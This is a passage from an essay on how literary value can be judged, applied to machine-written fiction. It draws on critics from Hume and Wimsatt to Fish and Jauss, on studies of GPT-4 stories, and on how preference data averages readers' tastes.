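Hume could accept much of this, because a reader who can't take up the position of a story's intended audience is prejudiced by his standard. He could say that such a reader needs better training. Salesses's definition is harder for him to accept, because it reduces skill in reading to knowing what some audience expects. When workshop graduates agree about a story, they may be seeing the same thing in it, or they may have learned the same conventions.

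### A model's story about grief

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a story by an unreleased model. He had asked for a literary short story about AI and grief that was metafictional, meaning that it draws attention to its own making. The narrator is a language model whose grieving visitor, Mila, comes less and less often. The novelist Jeanette Winterson called the story "beautiful and moving" in the *Guardian*. In Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, another novelist, Lincoln Michel, read it as if a creative writing student had handed it in, and concluded that it wouldn't get past the first readers at a decent magazine.

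Michel reports that most of Winterson's essay is about why AI interests her. She thinks of it as "alternative intelligence" and values its capacity to be "other". The only part of the story she quotes includes a line in which the narrator curls its "non-fingers" around the idea of mourning because mourning, in its corpus, "is filled with oceans and silence and the color blue". Michel can't see why that would be a reason. A defender could reply that a narrator that knows mourning only from the words that appear near it would have weak reasons like this one, and that their weakness is sad. Michel also objects that mourning, oceans and blue appear nowhere else in the story, so the idea is never developed, and this is harder to answer.

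Michel's best points concern the story as a whole. Near the end the narrator reveals, as a twist, that somebody typed a prompt, but the first sentence has already listed the instructions. When Mila's visits become rarer, the story gives no hint whether she has recovered or sunk further into despair. It repeats its central idea in new metaphors without developing it, and the metaphors clash. One passage describes the making of the story in terms of nails, scaffolding, cut cloth, dye and a spell. Michel contrasts it with James Baldwin's "Sonny's Blues", whose narrator reads of his brother's arrest, feels a block of ice in his belly and describes that ice for several sentences. Michel does like one passage, about an update after which the narrator no longer remembers that selenium tastes of rubber bands. The passage works because the lost detail is specific and nobody else would miss it.

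These objections do what Isenberg thought criticism should do, since a reader who enjoyed the twist can turn back to the first sentence and will probably enjoy it less. Other lines still divide experienced readers. In an interview with *Vulture*, Ezra D. Feldman praised "grief, as I've learned, is a delta". Michel can't make sense of the line if "delta" means a river delta, and if it has its mathematical meaning, he doesn't see what there is to love about calling grief a difference.

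Michel was hardly neutral. He knew that a machine had written the story, he doesn't usually care about such writing, and he admits that he probably has biases like everyone else. He is also confident that the story's admirers would praise gibberish he wrote himself, but he didn't test this. Still, a critic's motives matter less when other readers can confirm the objection in the text. Winterson's praise, at least as Michel reports it, gives doubters little to check. Their disagreement is also about only one story, from a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

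### Reading GPT-4 closely

Almost two years earlier, a computer scientist and a literary scholar had tried a more patient kind of close reading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, Shanahan and Clarke (2023) imagined a novel about Effie, a servant in sixteenth-century Suffolk who falls asleep in a cupboard and wakes in the twenty-first century. In June 2023 Shanahan asked GPT-4 to write the opening, criticised the result and asked for revisions. He and Clarke then analysed the fragments as literature.

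Shanahan and Clarke noticed strengths and flaws that a single score for style would hide. GPT-4 still produced clichés such as "last embers of the day" and "destiny's hand" after being told to avoid them. They found one image astonishing, in which Effie traces the patterns in the wood like an acolyte before a relic, though other trained readers might count it as another cliché. They were especially impressed by the focalisation, Genette's term for limiting a narrative to what a character can know. Effie sees a carriage with no horses, and people whose faces are lit by glowing rectangles in their hands, and the narration describes them using only words she could have known.

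Close reading of this kind has to include the prompts. In one prompt, the user suggested that the wood of a cupboard was dead, then called it the bearer of stories. Shanahan and Clarke admire the model's description of the wood as silent but full of stories, and they think it departs from the user's suggestion that the wood is dead, but the idea of the stories came from the user. The metaphor of Effie as a stream does seem to have been the model's. In Nautilus' *Creative AIs Depend on Creative Humans* (2024), Clarke said that models produce exciting material only through sustained work with a person who gives sophisticated prompts and feedback. Shanahan and Clarke's study didn't measure how much that help mattered, and newer models may need less of it.

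Shanahan and Clarke also raised the temperature to 1.4, at which GPT-4 wrote "untell story yearned" and the word "oblivinging". They take the first as a possible hint at Effie's silenced voice, hear both "oblivion" and "living" in the second, and compare the passage with *Finnegans Wake*. They concede that it has obvious defects, and they value it mainly as a provocation for a human writer. They argue that random syllables would be new but worthless, whereas these words suit the images around them. That is a fair argument, but a critic who can interpret Joyce can find meaning in many texts. To find out how much of the meaning came from GPT-4, they would have had to read a shuffled version of the passage just as generously, preferably without knowing which version was which.

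## The view that the maker is part of what is judged

Some critics would say that GPT-4's words have no meaning, because a program doesn't mean anything by them. Others allow that the words may mean something, but think nobody can say how good they are without knowing what the writer was doing. Still others mainly object to praising the person who typed the prompt. The first objection is about meaning, the second about value and the third about credit, but people often confuse them. A stolen poem, for example, may be very good even though the plagiarist deserves no credit for it.

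### The case for leaving the author out

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the literary scholar W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. (Beardsley later proposed unity, complexity and intensity as criteria.) If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do, but a failed poem is poor evidence of the plan, and the critic has to look for it elsewhere. Even knowing the plan wouldn't settle much about whether the poem is good, since a murderer can also carry out a plan perfectly. Wimsatt and Beardsley compared a poem to a pudding, which is judged by whether it works.

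Wimsatt and Beardsley also argued that a poem's meaning is public because its language belongs to the public. John Donne wrote that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares", and a scholar who knew of his interest in astronomy took this as a reference to the new theory that the earth goes round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley replied that the earth's motion round the sun is smooth and never stops. Donne's next line has people working out what the movement "did and meant", which suggests an earthquake. They still allowed some biographical evidence, because an author's own use of a word can be part of what it means.

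The French critic Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He quoted a sentence about women from Balzac's story *Sarrasine* and said nobody could ever know whether it gives the hero's view, Balzac's own or common wisdom. For Barthes, a text is a mixture of earlier writings that comes together only in the reader, and giving it an author closes off readings that should stay open. Wimsatt and Beardsley were less permissive, since they thought the scholar had misread Donne.

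On either account, a critic can judge a model's poem in the same way as a person's. But Wimsatt and Beardsley assumed, quoting another scholar, that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". Their advice to ignore a poet's intentions gives critics little guidance on a poem that nobody intended.

### Whether words need someone to mean them

In "Against Theory" (1982), the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a walker who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. The walker can read it without thinking about the author. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the poem's second stanza below the first. As Bewes restates the argument in *What if?*, either some agent wrote the lines, perhaps the sea itself or the poet's ghost, or they are random marks that resemble words and mean nothing. The walker had assumed an author all along without noticing.

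Knapp and Michaels concluded that a text's meaning is what its author intended. They didn't offer this as a method of interpretation, and they said the outcome of the argument had no practical consequences. Their claim gives a critic no reason to read Wordsworth's letters. It also doesn't determine a text's value, because a pattern in the sand could be beautiful without meaning anything.

*Again Theory* (2023), a forum that Matthew Kirschenbaum edited for *Critical Inquiry*'s blog, revisited Knapp and Michaels's beach example with language models in mind. According to Katz's *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), their position implies that ChatGPT's outputs aren't really texts, and that people who find meaning in them are under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant one.

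Another contributor, Underwood (2023), drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. Language models imitate huge collections of writing, not individual minds, and Underwood argued that their success supports the idea, shared by Barthes and Michel Foucault, that meaning belongs largely to a common system of language. But Underwood added that to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, OpenAI had to train it to tell its own words from the user's, so even a language model needed a provisional version of what Foucault called the "author-function".

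Fluent output doesn't refute Knapp and Michaels, since the poem on the beach was fluent too. A better objection is that a model, unlike a wave, has learned how people use words. If a user changes "grandmother" to "landlord" in a prompt, the rest of the story will change to suit. Bunz (2026) argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that models calculate meaning in a way fundamentally different from ours, even where the results look alike. If so, "accident" and "intention" don't cover all the possibilities.

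Readers also find things in human writing that its authors never consciously put there. Bewes cites Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which traces the history of African Americans in works by Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those authors had in mind. Katz describes a student who imitates academic prose to get a good grade. The teacher can see which phrases came from school and where the student patched the gaps, but the student wouldn't recognise this as what the essay was meant to say. Knapp and Michaels could stretch "intention" to cover such cases. The critic Nicholas Brown suggests that an intention needn't be an event in the artist's mind, and that a purpose visible in the work itself would count. By that standard, a model's story whose ending grows out of its opening might also have an intention.

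A more ordinary reply is that the intention belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. Knapp and Michaels's own essay is compatible with this. Scientists later climb out of a submarine, and one shouts that it worked. The marks on the beach now mean something, because somebody used the sea to write them. But the scientists presumably chose the poem in advance, while someone who asks a model for "a sad story about a grandmother" intends the subject and mood without choosing any of the sentences. If they then read the story, keep it and publish it under their name, they also adopt its sentences, much as a person who signs a greeting card adopts the verse inside. That is enough to make the words theirs, but it doesn't show that they thought about each one.

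### The same words in another category

The philosopher Kendall Walton connected a work's origin with the qualities people see in it, and so with its value. In "Categories of Art" (1970) he accepted Sibley's view that a work's grace or tension depends on plain features such as lines and colours, and added that it also depends on the category in which people perceive the work. Savčić (2025) explains in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* that Walton calls a feature standard for a category if works need it to belong, as paintings need to be flat; variable if it makes no difference to belonging, like a painting's particular colours; and contra-standard if it tends to exclude a work, like an object sticking out of the canvas.

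Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which all have the shapes and colours of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces that rise and fall like relief maps. These people would see Picasso's original as a perfectly flat guernica, and would notice its flatness rather than the screaming figures, which every guernica has. Walton suggests that they might find the picture "cold, stark, lifeless", while we find it violent, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020).

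Walton didn't think both societies were right. The correct category depends partly on how well the work fits it and how rewarding the work is when people see it that way. It also depends on what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised. The last two are historical facts, so looking at the canvas alone can't settle whether *Guernica* is violent or lifeless.

This helps explain the case of the editor who received sixty stories about Mara. To someone reading the first as a literary short story, the cold tea and the forgiving rain seem chosen from many possible details. By the sixtieth, the editor has learned to recognise a category something like "assistant prose", in which cold drinks, forgiving weather and a door left open are standard, so they express about as little as the flatness of a painting. If the paragraph did come from an assistant, the editor's later,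 duller impression may well be correct. If it came from a notebook of 1950, the editor is judging it in the wrong category and should reread it in the right one.

This seems the strongest reason to want to know where a text came from, because it affects what a careful reader should see in it. But it doesn't justify marking down everything a model writes. Walton required that people be able to perceive whether a work belongs to a category, so "etchings" is not one of his categories, but "things that look like etchings" is. A model's story therefore doesn't belong in the category of assistant prose if it has none of that prose's usual habits.

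Savčić draws a harsher conclusion about AICAN, an image generator whose training penalised it for imitating established styles. Its images belong to no established category and have no artist's intention behind them, so Savčić argues that no category is the correct one and that people should treat them as aesthetic objects, not artworks. The argument is weaker for a sonnet from a language model, because the sonnet is a well-established category and the person who asked for the poem intended people to read it as a sonnet.

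### Work as achievement

In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a leading authority called "the masterpiece" of Vermeer. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren had forged it, initially to humiliate the critics who had ignored his own work. Learning that the picture is a forgery doesn't change how it looks, so it is hard to say why anyone should think less of it. Dutton answered in a 1979 article, *Artistic Crimes*, that every work of art is partly a performance, and that a forgery misrepresents what somebody achieved.

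Dutton describes a listener, Smith, who loves the dazzling speed of a new Liszt recording until a friend tells him that the engineers sped up the tape. The sounds haven't changed, but Smith thought he was hearing how fast a pianist could play. Dutton makes a similar point about driftwood mistaken for a carving. Once we know it's driftwood, we can still call it jagged or even graceful, but not witty or economical, because those words praise what a maker did.

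This argument concerns value as well as credit. Dutton thinks that Schubert's song "Erlkönig" is good partly because it solves problems in setting Goethe's poem to music, such as how one singer can present three voices. A listener who hears only pleasant sounds has missed some of what is good about it.

It is hard to say what has been achieved when a model writes a sonnet. Walton, commenting on a draft of Dutton's article, remarked that if an all-powerful God made the Grand Canyon, the result was "too easy to be impressive". Rhyme and metre are similarly easy for current models. But ease alone can't be the problem. Wimsatt and Beardsley quote the poet A. E. Housman, who said that whole stanzas would come into his head on walks after a pint of beer at lunch. Few readers think less of the poems for that. Dutton could reply that Housman still did something remarkable with the forms available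 to him, however little effort it took.

Dutton also expected technology to change what counts as achievement. If listeners came to accept sped-up recordings, they would praise the engineers for them, and he wouldn't object as long as everyone knew the recordings were sped up. By this standard, a model's story could be an achievement by the people who built the model, or by a user who worked hard on the story, but a different achievement from a novelist's. A jury reading blind can't tell which kind of achievement it is rewarding, and this is partly why machine-written entries lead to disputes over prizes.

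He called it philistine to treat a forgery as worthless, and equally philistine to say that its origin makes no difference. Some of van Meegeren's pictures might have deserved a place in a museum if they had really been seventeenth-century work. But the later ones were bad, and Dutton suggests that experts accepted them because earlier fakes had already changed their idea of a Vermeer. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* likewise argues that an undetected forgery does harm beyond the forged work. Readers who mistook many assistant stories for human ones might come to misjudge human stories too.

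### Counting choices

In the widely read essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) brought meaning, value and credit together. He proposed that art results from making a lot of choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which makes the story bland, or by mimicking one writer, which makes it derivative.

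This is fairly convincing as an argument about credit. Someone who types one sentence and receives a novel hasn't done what novelists do. Chiang accepts that a person who gave a program enough detailed instructions might deserve to be called the author. He discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang doubts that companies would want to sell tools that demand so much work. The Common Reader objects that users can already prompt a model repeatedly and get very different choices from it.

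Some of these choices give a person more control than others. Picking the best of 1,000 finished drafts takes about ten yes-or-no decisions, if each one halves the pile. The person accepts every word of the chosen draft but can't adjust any of them separately. Editing that draft line by line allows thousands more decisions, so "I prompted it and chose the best one" can describe very different amounts of authorship.

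The argument from choices is weaker as an argument about value. A bad novelist makes as many choices as a good one. A model also doesn't literally average other people's stories, since one prompt can yield many different ones. Chiang is right that a thriller would suffer if someone replaced every sentence with another of the same meaning, but this shows only that wording matters, not that a person has to choose it. He also called machine-written fiction "terrible", but he was judging the models of 2024. Wong (2024) replied within a week, in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, that AI art was real, though not revolutionary.

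Chiang's other argument is that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. To be worth having, he says, an apology must be sincere but needn't be original. The same goes for a child's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew an advertisement in which a father used its model Gemini to write one. Chiang thinks a novel is also an act of communication, and that it is new partly because it comes from one person's life.

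Wimsatt and Beardsley would have disagreed with him. They distinguished poems from practical messages, which succeed only if the listener works out what the speaker intended. Apologies and fan letters are practical messages, and the dispute is over how far literature resembles them. A memoir of bereavement clearly does, because learning that nobody died changes more for the reader than who deserves the credit. A similar discovery would take very little away from a comic poem about a goldfish.

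Most fiction lies between the two. Nobody thought Mara existed, so her grief was never testimony. But some readers go to a story about grief hoping to learn from a writer who knows about it. A model has learned from what thousands of bereaved people wrote, and its account could be accurate. Still, readers have no one's assurance of that unless someone who knows grief has checked the story and vouches for it.

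### Writing in one pass

The literary scholar Katherine Elkins is more concerned with how a model writes than with whether it means anything. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026), she describes an "AI-Fiction Paradox". Developers have taken serious legal risks to train models on modern books, including tens of thousands of works of fiction, yet she finds that the models still struggle to write compelling long fiction.

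Part of her explanation is that a good plot has to surprise readers as it unfolds and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues to Wickham's evasiveness. A novelist who thinks of a twist in chapter twenty can go back and prepare for it in chapter three, but a model that writes in a single pass can't change what it has already written. Details also change in importance, as when a dull dinner guest turns out to be the murderer. And a novel's emotional movement has to work across words, sentences, scenes and the whole book at once.

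Elkins supports this with NoCha, a 2024 test in which models judged claims about novels. The models averaged 59.8 per cent accuracy when a single sentence could settle the claim, and 41.6 per cent when they had to reason across the whole book. As she says, the test measures understanding rather than plotting, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. She also cites work at Anthropic in which a model chose possible rhymes before starting a line of verse, so models do plan ahead, at least over short distances.

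None of this requires a reader to know who or what wrote the book. If a twist comes from nowhere, a critic can point to the earlier chapters that should have prepared for it, and could make the same complaint about a human novelist who never revised. Elkins sees no reason to assume that models will remain unable to write stories that move people. Her lab has had its best results when a person repeatedly plans and revises with the model. In the lab's preliminary findings on complete novels, the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on the prompts, the form of access and the workflow. A critic who knows only that a model wrote a novel therefore knows rather little about how it was made.

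## The view that value depends on communities of readers

Elkins thinks models may learn to write stories that move people, but readers want to be moved in different ways. A romance reader insists on a happy ending that a literary editor may dislike. On the fourth view of literary judgement, the romance reader can be right about romance and the editor about literary fiction, and no further standard makes one community's taste better than the other's. Defenders of this view have to explain why experts often agree and why some books have pleased readers for centuries.

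### Taste and social position

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people learn taste, though those who learn it early mistake it for a gift. Surveys showed that people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed their level of education and, after that, their social origin. Origin mattered most for the avant-garde and other art that schools didn't teach. Bourdieu wrote that "taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier", so someone who calls a novel vulgar also shows other people his own social position.

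According to Bourdieu, working-class audiences wanted to believe in the characters of a novel or play and get involved with them, and they disliked formal experiments that kept them at a distance. Educated audiences had learned to attend to how a work was made. Kant had separated pleasure in beauty from ordinary enjoyment, and Bourdieu thought this separation expressed the outlook of people whose lives were comfortable enough to allow detachment. A reader who gets involved with the characters might pity Mara at her grandmother's window, while one who attends to how the story is made might notice its clichés.

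Even the way educated people look at art has a history. Bourdieu cites the art historian Michael Baxandall on fifteenth-century Italy, where clients of painters such as Piero della Francesca wanted value for money and admired a picture partly for its expensive gold and ultramarine.

Bourdieu's data came from France in the 1960s and 1970s, as Weininger (2009) notes, and class may divide readers differently elsewhere. His argument also has a gap, because skill at algebra depends on schooling and family too, and nobody concludes that algebra is only a mark of class. His defenders can reply that people can check an answer in algebra without sharing the mathematician's upbringing. A check of that kind is much harder to find for a novel.

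### Good for whom

The American critic Barbara Herrnstein Smith turned this into a general theory of value. In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), she argued that a work's value is the changing result of many things, including who reads it, for what purpose and in what circumstances. Smith, who had edited Shakespeare's sonnets, describes how some that she once found crude became her favourites.

On her account, a person who calls a story good is in effect estimating that it will do certain things well for certain readers in certain conditions. People usually leave the readers and conditions unstated. A magazine editor may be thinking of subscribers and a parent at bedtime of a tired child, so they can disagree about a story without either being wrong. By this reasoning, a score of 8 out of 10 is incomplete unless the scorer says who is supposed to enjoy the story.

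Smith's reply to Hume is the strongest part of the case. Hume attributed disagreement with his true judges to defects in the readers, such as prejudice or lack of practice. Smith objected that any community can treat its own taste as healthy and explain other tastes as defects, so no amount of disagreement would count against the theory.

Smith answered his argument from Homer's long success by comparing the survival of literary works to that of species. A poem that suits its first readers gets copied, taught and imitated. Later readers then learn what poetry is partly from that poem, so its survival helps to produce the taste that approves of it. This doesn't fully explain why Homer outlasted so many other poets whom schools also taught. But he may be like a species that does well almost everywhere, in that he suits an unusual number of communities. That would be a real merit, though it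 would still depend on those communities.

### A poem made of surnames

The literary theorist Stanley Fish went further and argued that communities produce even the features that readers think they find in a text. In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, he describes teaching two classes in the same room in Buffalo, New York, one morning in 1971. He left the first class's reading assignment on the blackboard, a column of surnames of scholars who wrote about language: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, the last with a question mark because Fish had forgotten how to spell it. He drew a frame round the names, wrote "p. 43" above it and told the second class, which was studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, that it was a poem of that kind.

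The students interpreted it at once. Jacobs suggested Jacob's ladder, by which people climb to heaven. They linked Rosenbaum, German for "rose tree", to the Virgin Mary, who is often called a rose without thorns. They read Thorne as the crown of thorns and Ohman as "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". One student counted the letters and found that S, O and N were the most prominent. Fish reports the same result at nine or ten universities, even when the participants knew about the assignment.

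The students were told that the text was a poem and then found poetic qualities in it, rather than noticing the qualities first and concluding that it was a poem. In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), Fish had already called groups that share such habits interpretive communities. Their members agree because they learned to read in the same way. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, he concluded that agreement is evidence of a community's power and not of a stable object that everyone has seen correctly.

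Fish's trained students found unity and complexity in a list of names on a blackboard that nobody had composed as a poem, which is a problem for anyone who relies on general criteria. The same could happen with a machine's poem, or with the scrambled GPT-4 passage that Shanahan and Clarke compared to *Finnegans Wake*. But Fish asked his students what the poem meant, not whether it was any good. They also had trouble with one name, Hayes, which Fish mentions and sets aside. And an editor who reads sixty submissions in a week brings the same training and expectations to each but still likes some more than others, so the texts must account for part of the difference. Fish could answer that the editor's community decided which differences count. That seems plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that readers make the poems themselves.

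### Madame Bovary and its rival

Communities also change their minds, and the German scholar Hans Robert Jauss tried to explain how. In *Literary History as a Challenge to Literary Theory* (1970), he used "horizon of expectations" to mean what readers expect of a new work based on its genre, the books they already know and the contrast between literary and everyday language. Cervantes relies on such a horizon in *Don Quixote*, where he raises the expectations of a tale of knighthood to parody them.

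Jauss's main example comes from 1857, when two French novels on the scandalous subject of adultery appeared. Ernest Feydeau's *Fanny* went through thirteen editions in a year. His friend Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* led to an obscenity trial but sold less well at first. Jauss thinks the difference lay in the narration. Feydeau wrote an intimate confession in a flowery style. Flaubert's narrator was so impersonal that one critic said a story-telling machine made of English steel would work in the same way. A small circle of readers admired *Madame Bovary*, and as its fame spread, more people learned to read in the way it required. They then found *Fanny* unbearable, and hardly anyone reads it now.

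If someone had asked ordinary Parisian novel-readers in 1857 to choose between passages from Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* and Feydeau's *Fanny*, they would probably have preferred *Fanny*. A model trained on those choices would have learned to write like Feydeau. Preference data depends on when it was collected as well as on who was asked, and Flaubert's eventual readers could not have taken part because his novel had not yet formed their taste.

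Jauss wasn't a thorough relativist, because he proposed to measure a work's artistic character by its distance from the expectations of its first readers. He called books that merely satisfy those expectations "culinary", and thought masterpieces can become culinary too, once everyone has grown used to them. But liking to have one's expectations upset is also the taste of a particular community. Many readers of detective stories would feel cheated by a novel that never named the murderer.

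### One average for two groups

A preference dataset records the choices of the people who were asked. The reward model in *StoryAlign* was trained partly on which stories had more readers on Douban, so it partly reflects the tastes of that Chinese website's users. This matters less if all readers want roughly the same thing. The invented example below shows what can happen when they don't. Two groups of 50 readers score three stories out of 10. The stories differ only in their endings.

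| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A: everything is resolved | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Story B: nothing is resolved | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Story C: half is resolved | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Story C has the highest average rating, though it is nobody's favourite. Training a model on these averages would reward the model for endings that all 100 readers find passable, even though each reader could have had a story they would rate 9.

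Pairwise comparisons lose even more information. Each of the three pairs splits the readers 50 to 50, so a reward model trained on the choices would score the stories equally. Kappa would be close to 0, just as if everyone had guessed, even though each reader has a definite taste. Asking everyone to choose again a month later would distinguish the two cases, because only readers who hadn't guessed would mostly repeat their choices.

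If Group 1 instead has 60 readers and Group 2 has 40, the averages become 6.2 for A, 4.8 for B and 6.0 for C, so the majority's favourite, A, beats the compromise, C. In pairwise comparisons A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and training can magnify a lead of that size until the model rarely writes anything else. Group 2 then gets stories it would score at 2, while the developers can truthfully report that readers preferred the model's style.

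An average is sometimes the right thing to use. A school that can buy only one book for all 100 readers might sensibly choose C. But a model can write A for one person and B for another, so it needs to compromise less than a school does. To take advantage of this, developers would have to record which raters made which choices, and the model would need information about which sort of reader it was writing for.

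### Fiction made to order

Many people deal with that last problem by telling the model exactly what they want. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with free chatbots that ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users had consented to the release of their conversations. In 34 per cent of the conversations, users asked for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play and erotica. About half of these requests were for fan fiction, which uses characters or settings from existing works, and 27 per cent were sexually explicit. Some were both.

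Two per cent of the fiction users accounted for over 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34 per cent of conversations, but only 7.1 per cent when Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user. The lower figure is a better guide to how common fiction requests were among users. Neither figure applies to chatbot users in general, because these chatbots were free, required no account and may have attracted unusual people.

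Still, prizes and reviews show almost no trace of this demand. One user asked for dozens of versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. The user supplied the characters' jobs, a magical car and the name of a school, and left the dialogue to the model. GPT-3.5 wrote a story in which Meredith's heart "skipped a beat" and she told her teenage mother that she came from the future. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is largely what the user asked for, though a workshop would cross out most of it. They argue that researchers should judge such stories in relation to the request, and that predictability isn't necessarily a fault in a genre like erotica.

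They make a similar reply to Chiang, who thinks art needs a great many small choices. Readers of fan fiction may care mainly about the large choices, such as which characters fall in love, and fan fiction sites already let people search for stories by these features.

It is harder to tell whether people liked what they got. Users with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated an earlier opening prompt about 42 per cent of the time on average, and the ten most prolific did so 85 per cent of the time. One person began almost the same story, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times. Gupta and colleagues suspect that people often enjoy seeing a familiar story turn out slightly differently. But this person often restarted from the same prompt and eventually included part of a reply in it, which looks at least as much like rejecting drafts until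 one was good enough. The researchers had only the conversations and couldn't ask the users, so their evidence for demand is much better than their evidence for satisfaction. Newer models may also satisfy the same people more often, or change what they ask for.

These users also complicate the idea of a community, because someone who orders, reads and deletes a story has no other readers of it to share a standard with. Fish would say that such a person still reads with habits learned from others, and the most prolific user's plot also appears in other fans' work. But Gupta and colleagues worry that stories tailored to individuals could leave people with fewer books in common. If that happened on a large scale, communities would have less to argue about, and their standards might weaken.

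### Tastes that depend on supply

People learn to like what they can get, so it is risky to measure value by their present preferences. A reader who has met only tidy endings will probably ask for more of them. The people who used those chatbots received replies averaging 385 words, so we can learn little from their requests about whether they would have enjoyed a good machine-written novel. Training a model on such preferences and then supplying more of the same could preserve tastes that readers would otherwise have outgrown. *Madame Bovary* shows that a book can create demand that no survey would have found beforehand.

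Smith's account of endurance provides a reply. Critics also learned their tastes from the books that schools and publishers had kept available. If being shaped by what was available discredits the time-travel fan's preference, it also discredits the professor's, and then nobody can provide the single standard.

That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't make first reactions a good target for training. Hume's advice to compare many works is useful even to someone who rejects his appeal to true judges. A developer could have romance readers read several kinds of romance over a few months before asking which they prefer. Their answers would still express the taste of romance readers, but that taste would be better informed.

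### Readers who notice more

The other main objection is that some readers see more in a text. Fish himself gives an example from Milton's lines about Bacchus, who first crushed "the sweet poison of misused wine" from the grape. A reader who knows that Bacchus is the god of wine expects Milton to condemn wine, and has to think again at "misused", which shifts the blame to those who drink too much. Someone who has never heard of Bacchus can't have that experience. The first reader therefore seems better placed to judge the lines.

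Bourdieu replies that noticing requires a code, which people learn, and that every community has its own. Which of two readers notices more therefore depends on what there is to notice. A fan of *Persona 4*, a Japanese role-playing game, will see at once whether the characters in a scene meet in the right food court and talk as they should. A professor of English who hasn't played the game will miss this but notice a worn-out metaphor that the fan passes over.

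This reply works against a general ranking of readers, but some observations can still be disputed. Michel objected that the twist in OpenAI's story about grief had already appeared in its first sentence, and a reader from any community could check this. Readers can be wrong about such things, and one who has missed them has a weaker claim to judge how well the story works. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books likewise called one of Fish's responses to a sentence absurd and refused to accept it on the strength of his "literary competence".

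This can't settle how much an observation should count. A workshop teacher and the person who requested the Meredith Lexington story could both recognise Meredith's meeting with her teenage mother as a stock scene of time-travel fiction. The teacher would probably write "predictable" in the margin, but the person who requested the story had asked for that scene dozens of times.

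## Can readers be trained to agree?

Trained readers may agree because they notice the same things in a text or because they learned the same conventions. Researchers have measured agreement about poems, essays and stories for about a century, but it is often hard to tell which of these reasons explains the agreement they found.

### Thirteen unsigned poems

In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave lecture audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere sheets of poems without the poets' names and asked for written comments. Most respondents were undergraduates studying English. They had a week and wrote anonymously, and Richards told them only that the poems were perhaps a mixed lot. In *Practical Criticism* (1929) he reports that about 60 per cent of the audience handed in comments, and that most of them had read each poem on at least four occasions.

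The book covers thirteen poems. These are Richards's estimates of the verdicts on seven of them, in percentages:

| Poet | Favourable | Unfavourable | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| G. A. Studdert Kennedy | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Christina Rossetti | 51 | 43 | 6 |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins | 31 | 59 | 10 |
| John Donne | 30 | 42 | 28 |
| D. H. Lawrence | 19 | 66 | 15 |
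| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow | 5 | 92 | 3 |

Richards warned against relying on these figures, which were rough. The experiment still has a reputation as a scandal. Bredin's *I. A. Richards and the Philosophy of Practical Criticism* quotes an account that calls the result "horrifying" and groups Rossetti with Donne and Hopkins as poets the students failed to appreciate. That is fair for Hopkins, but about half the verdicts on Rossetti were favourable, even though Richards had accidentally left a word out of her third line. The readers were mostly divided, and Longfellow's was the only poem on which more than two-thirds took the same side. Even that vote doesn't show that they were right, because they may have disliked the poem either because it is bad or because they had all learned to dislike verses about churchyards.

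The comments are more useful than the votes because they show differences between readers whom a rating form would have recorded as agreeing. One of the poems was a passage about living nobly by the Victorian poet Philip James Bailey. One admirer praised its rugged metre, in which the words seemed to tumble over one another, and another praised its gentle motion.

Richards sorted the causes of misreading into ten kinds. He was most disturbed by the failure to make out a poem's plain sense, which even devoted readers often got wrong. Some readers couldn't hear the movement of the verse. Others judged a poem by the pictures it called up, or by a private memory that had nothing to do with it. Some had a "stock response", an emotion they had ready beforehand that the poem merely set off. Richards also listed sentimentality and its opposite, inhibition. Some readers let their own beliefs decide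 whether a religious poem was good. Others expected every poem to use a technique that had worked in an earlier one, a mistake Richards compared to judging pianists by their hair. Others came with a theory of what all poetry ought to be.

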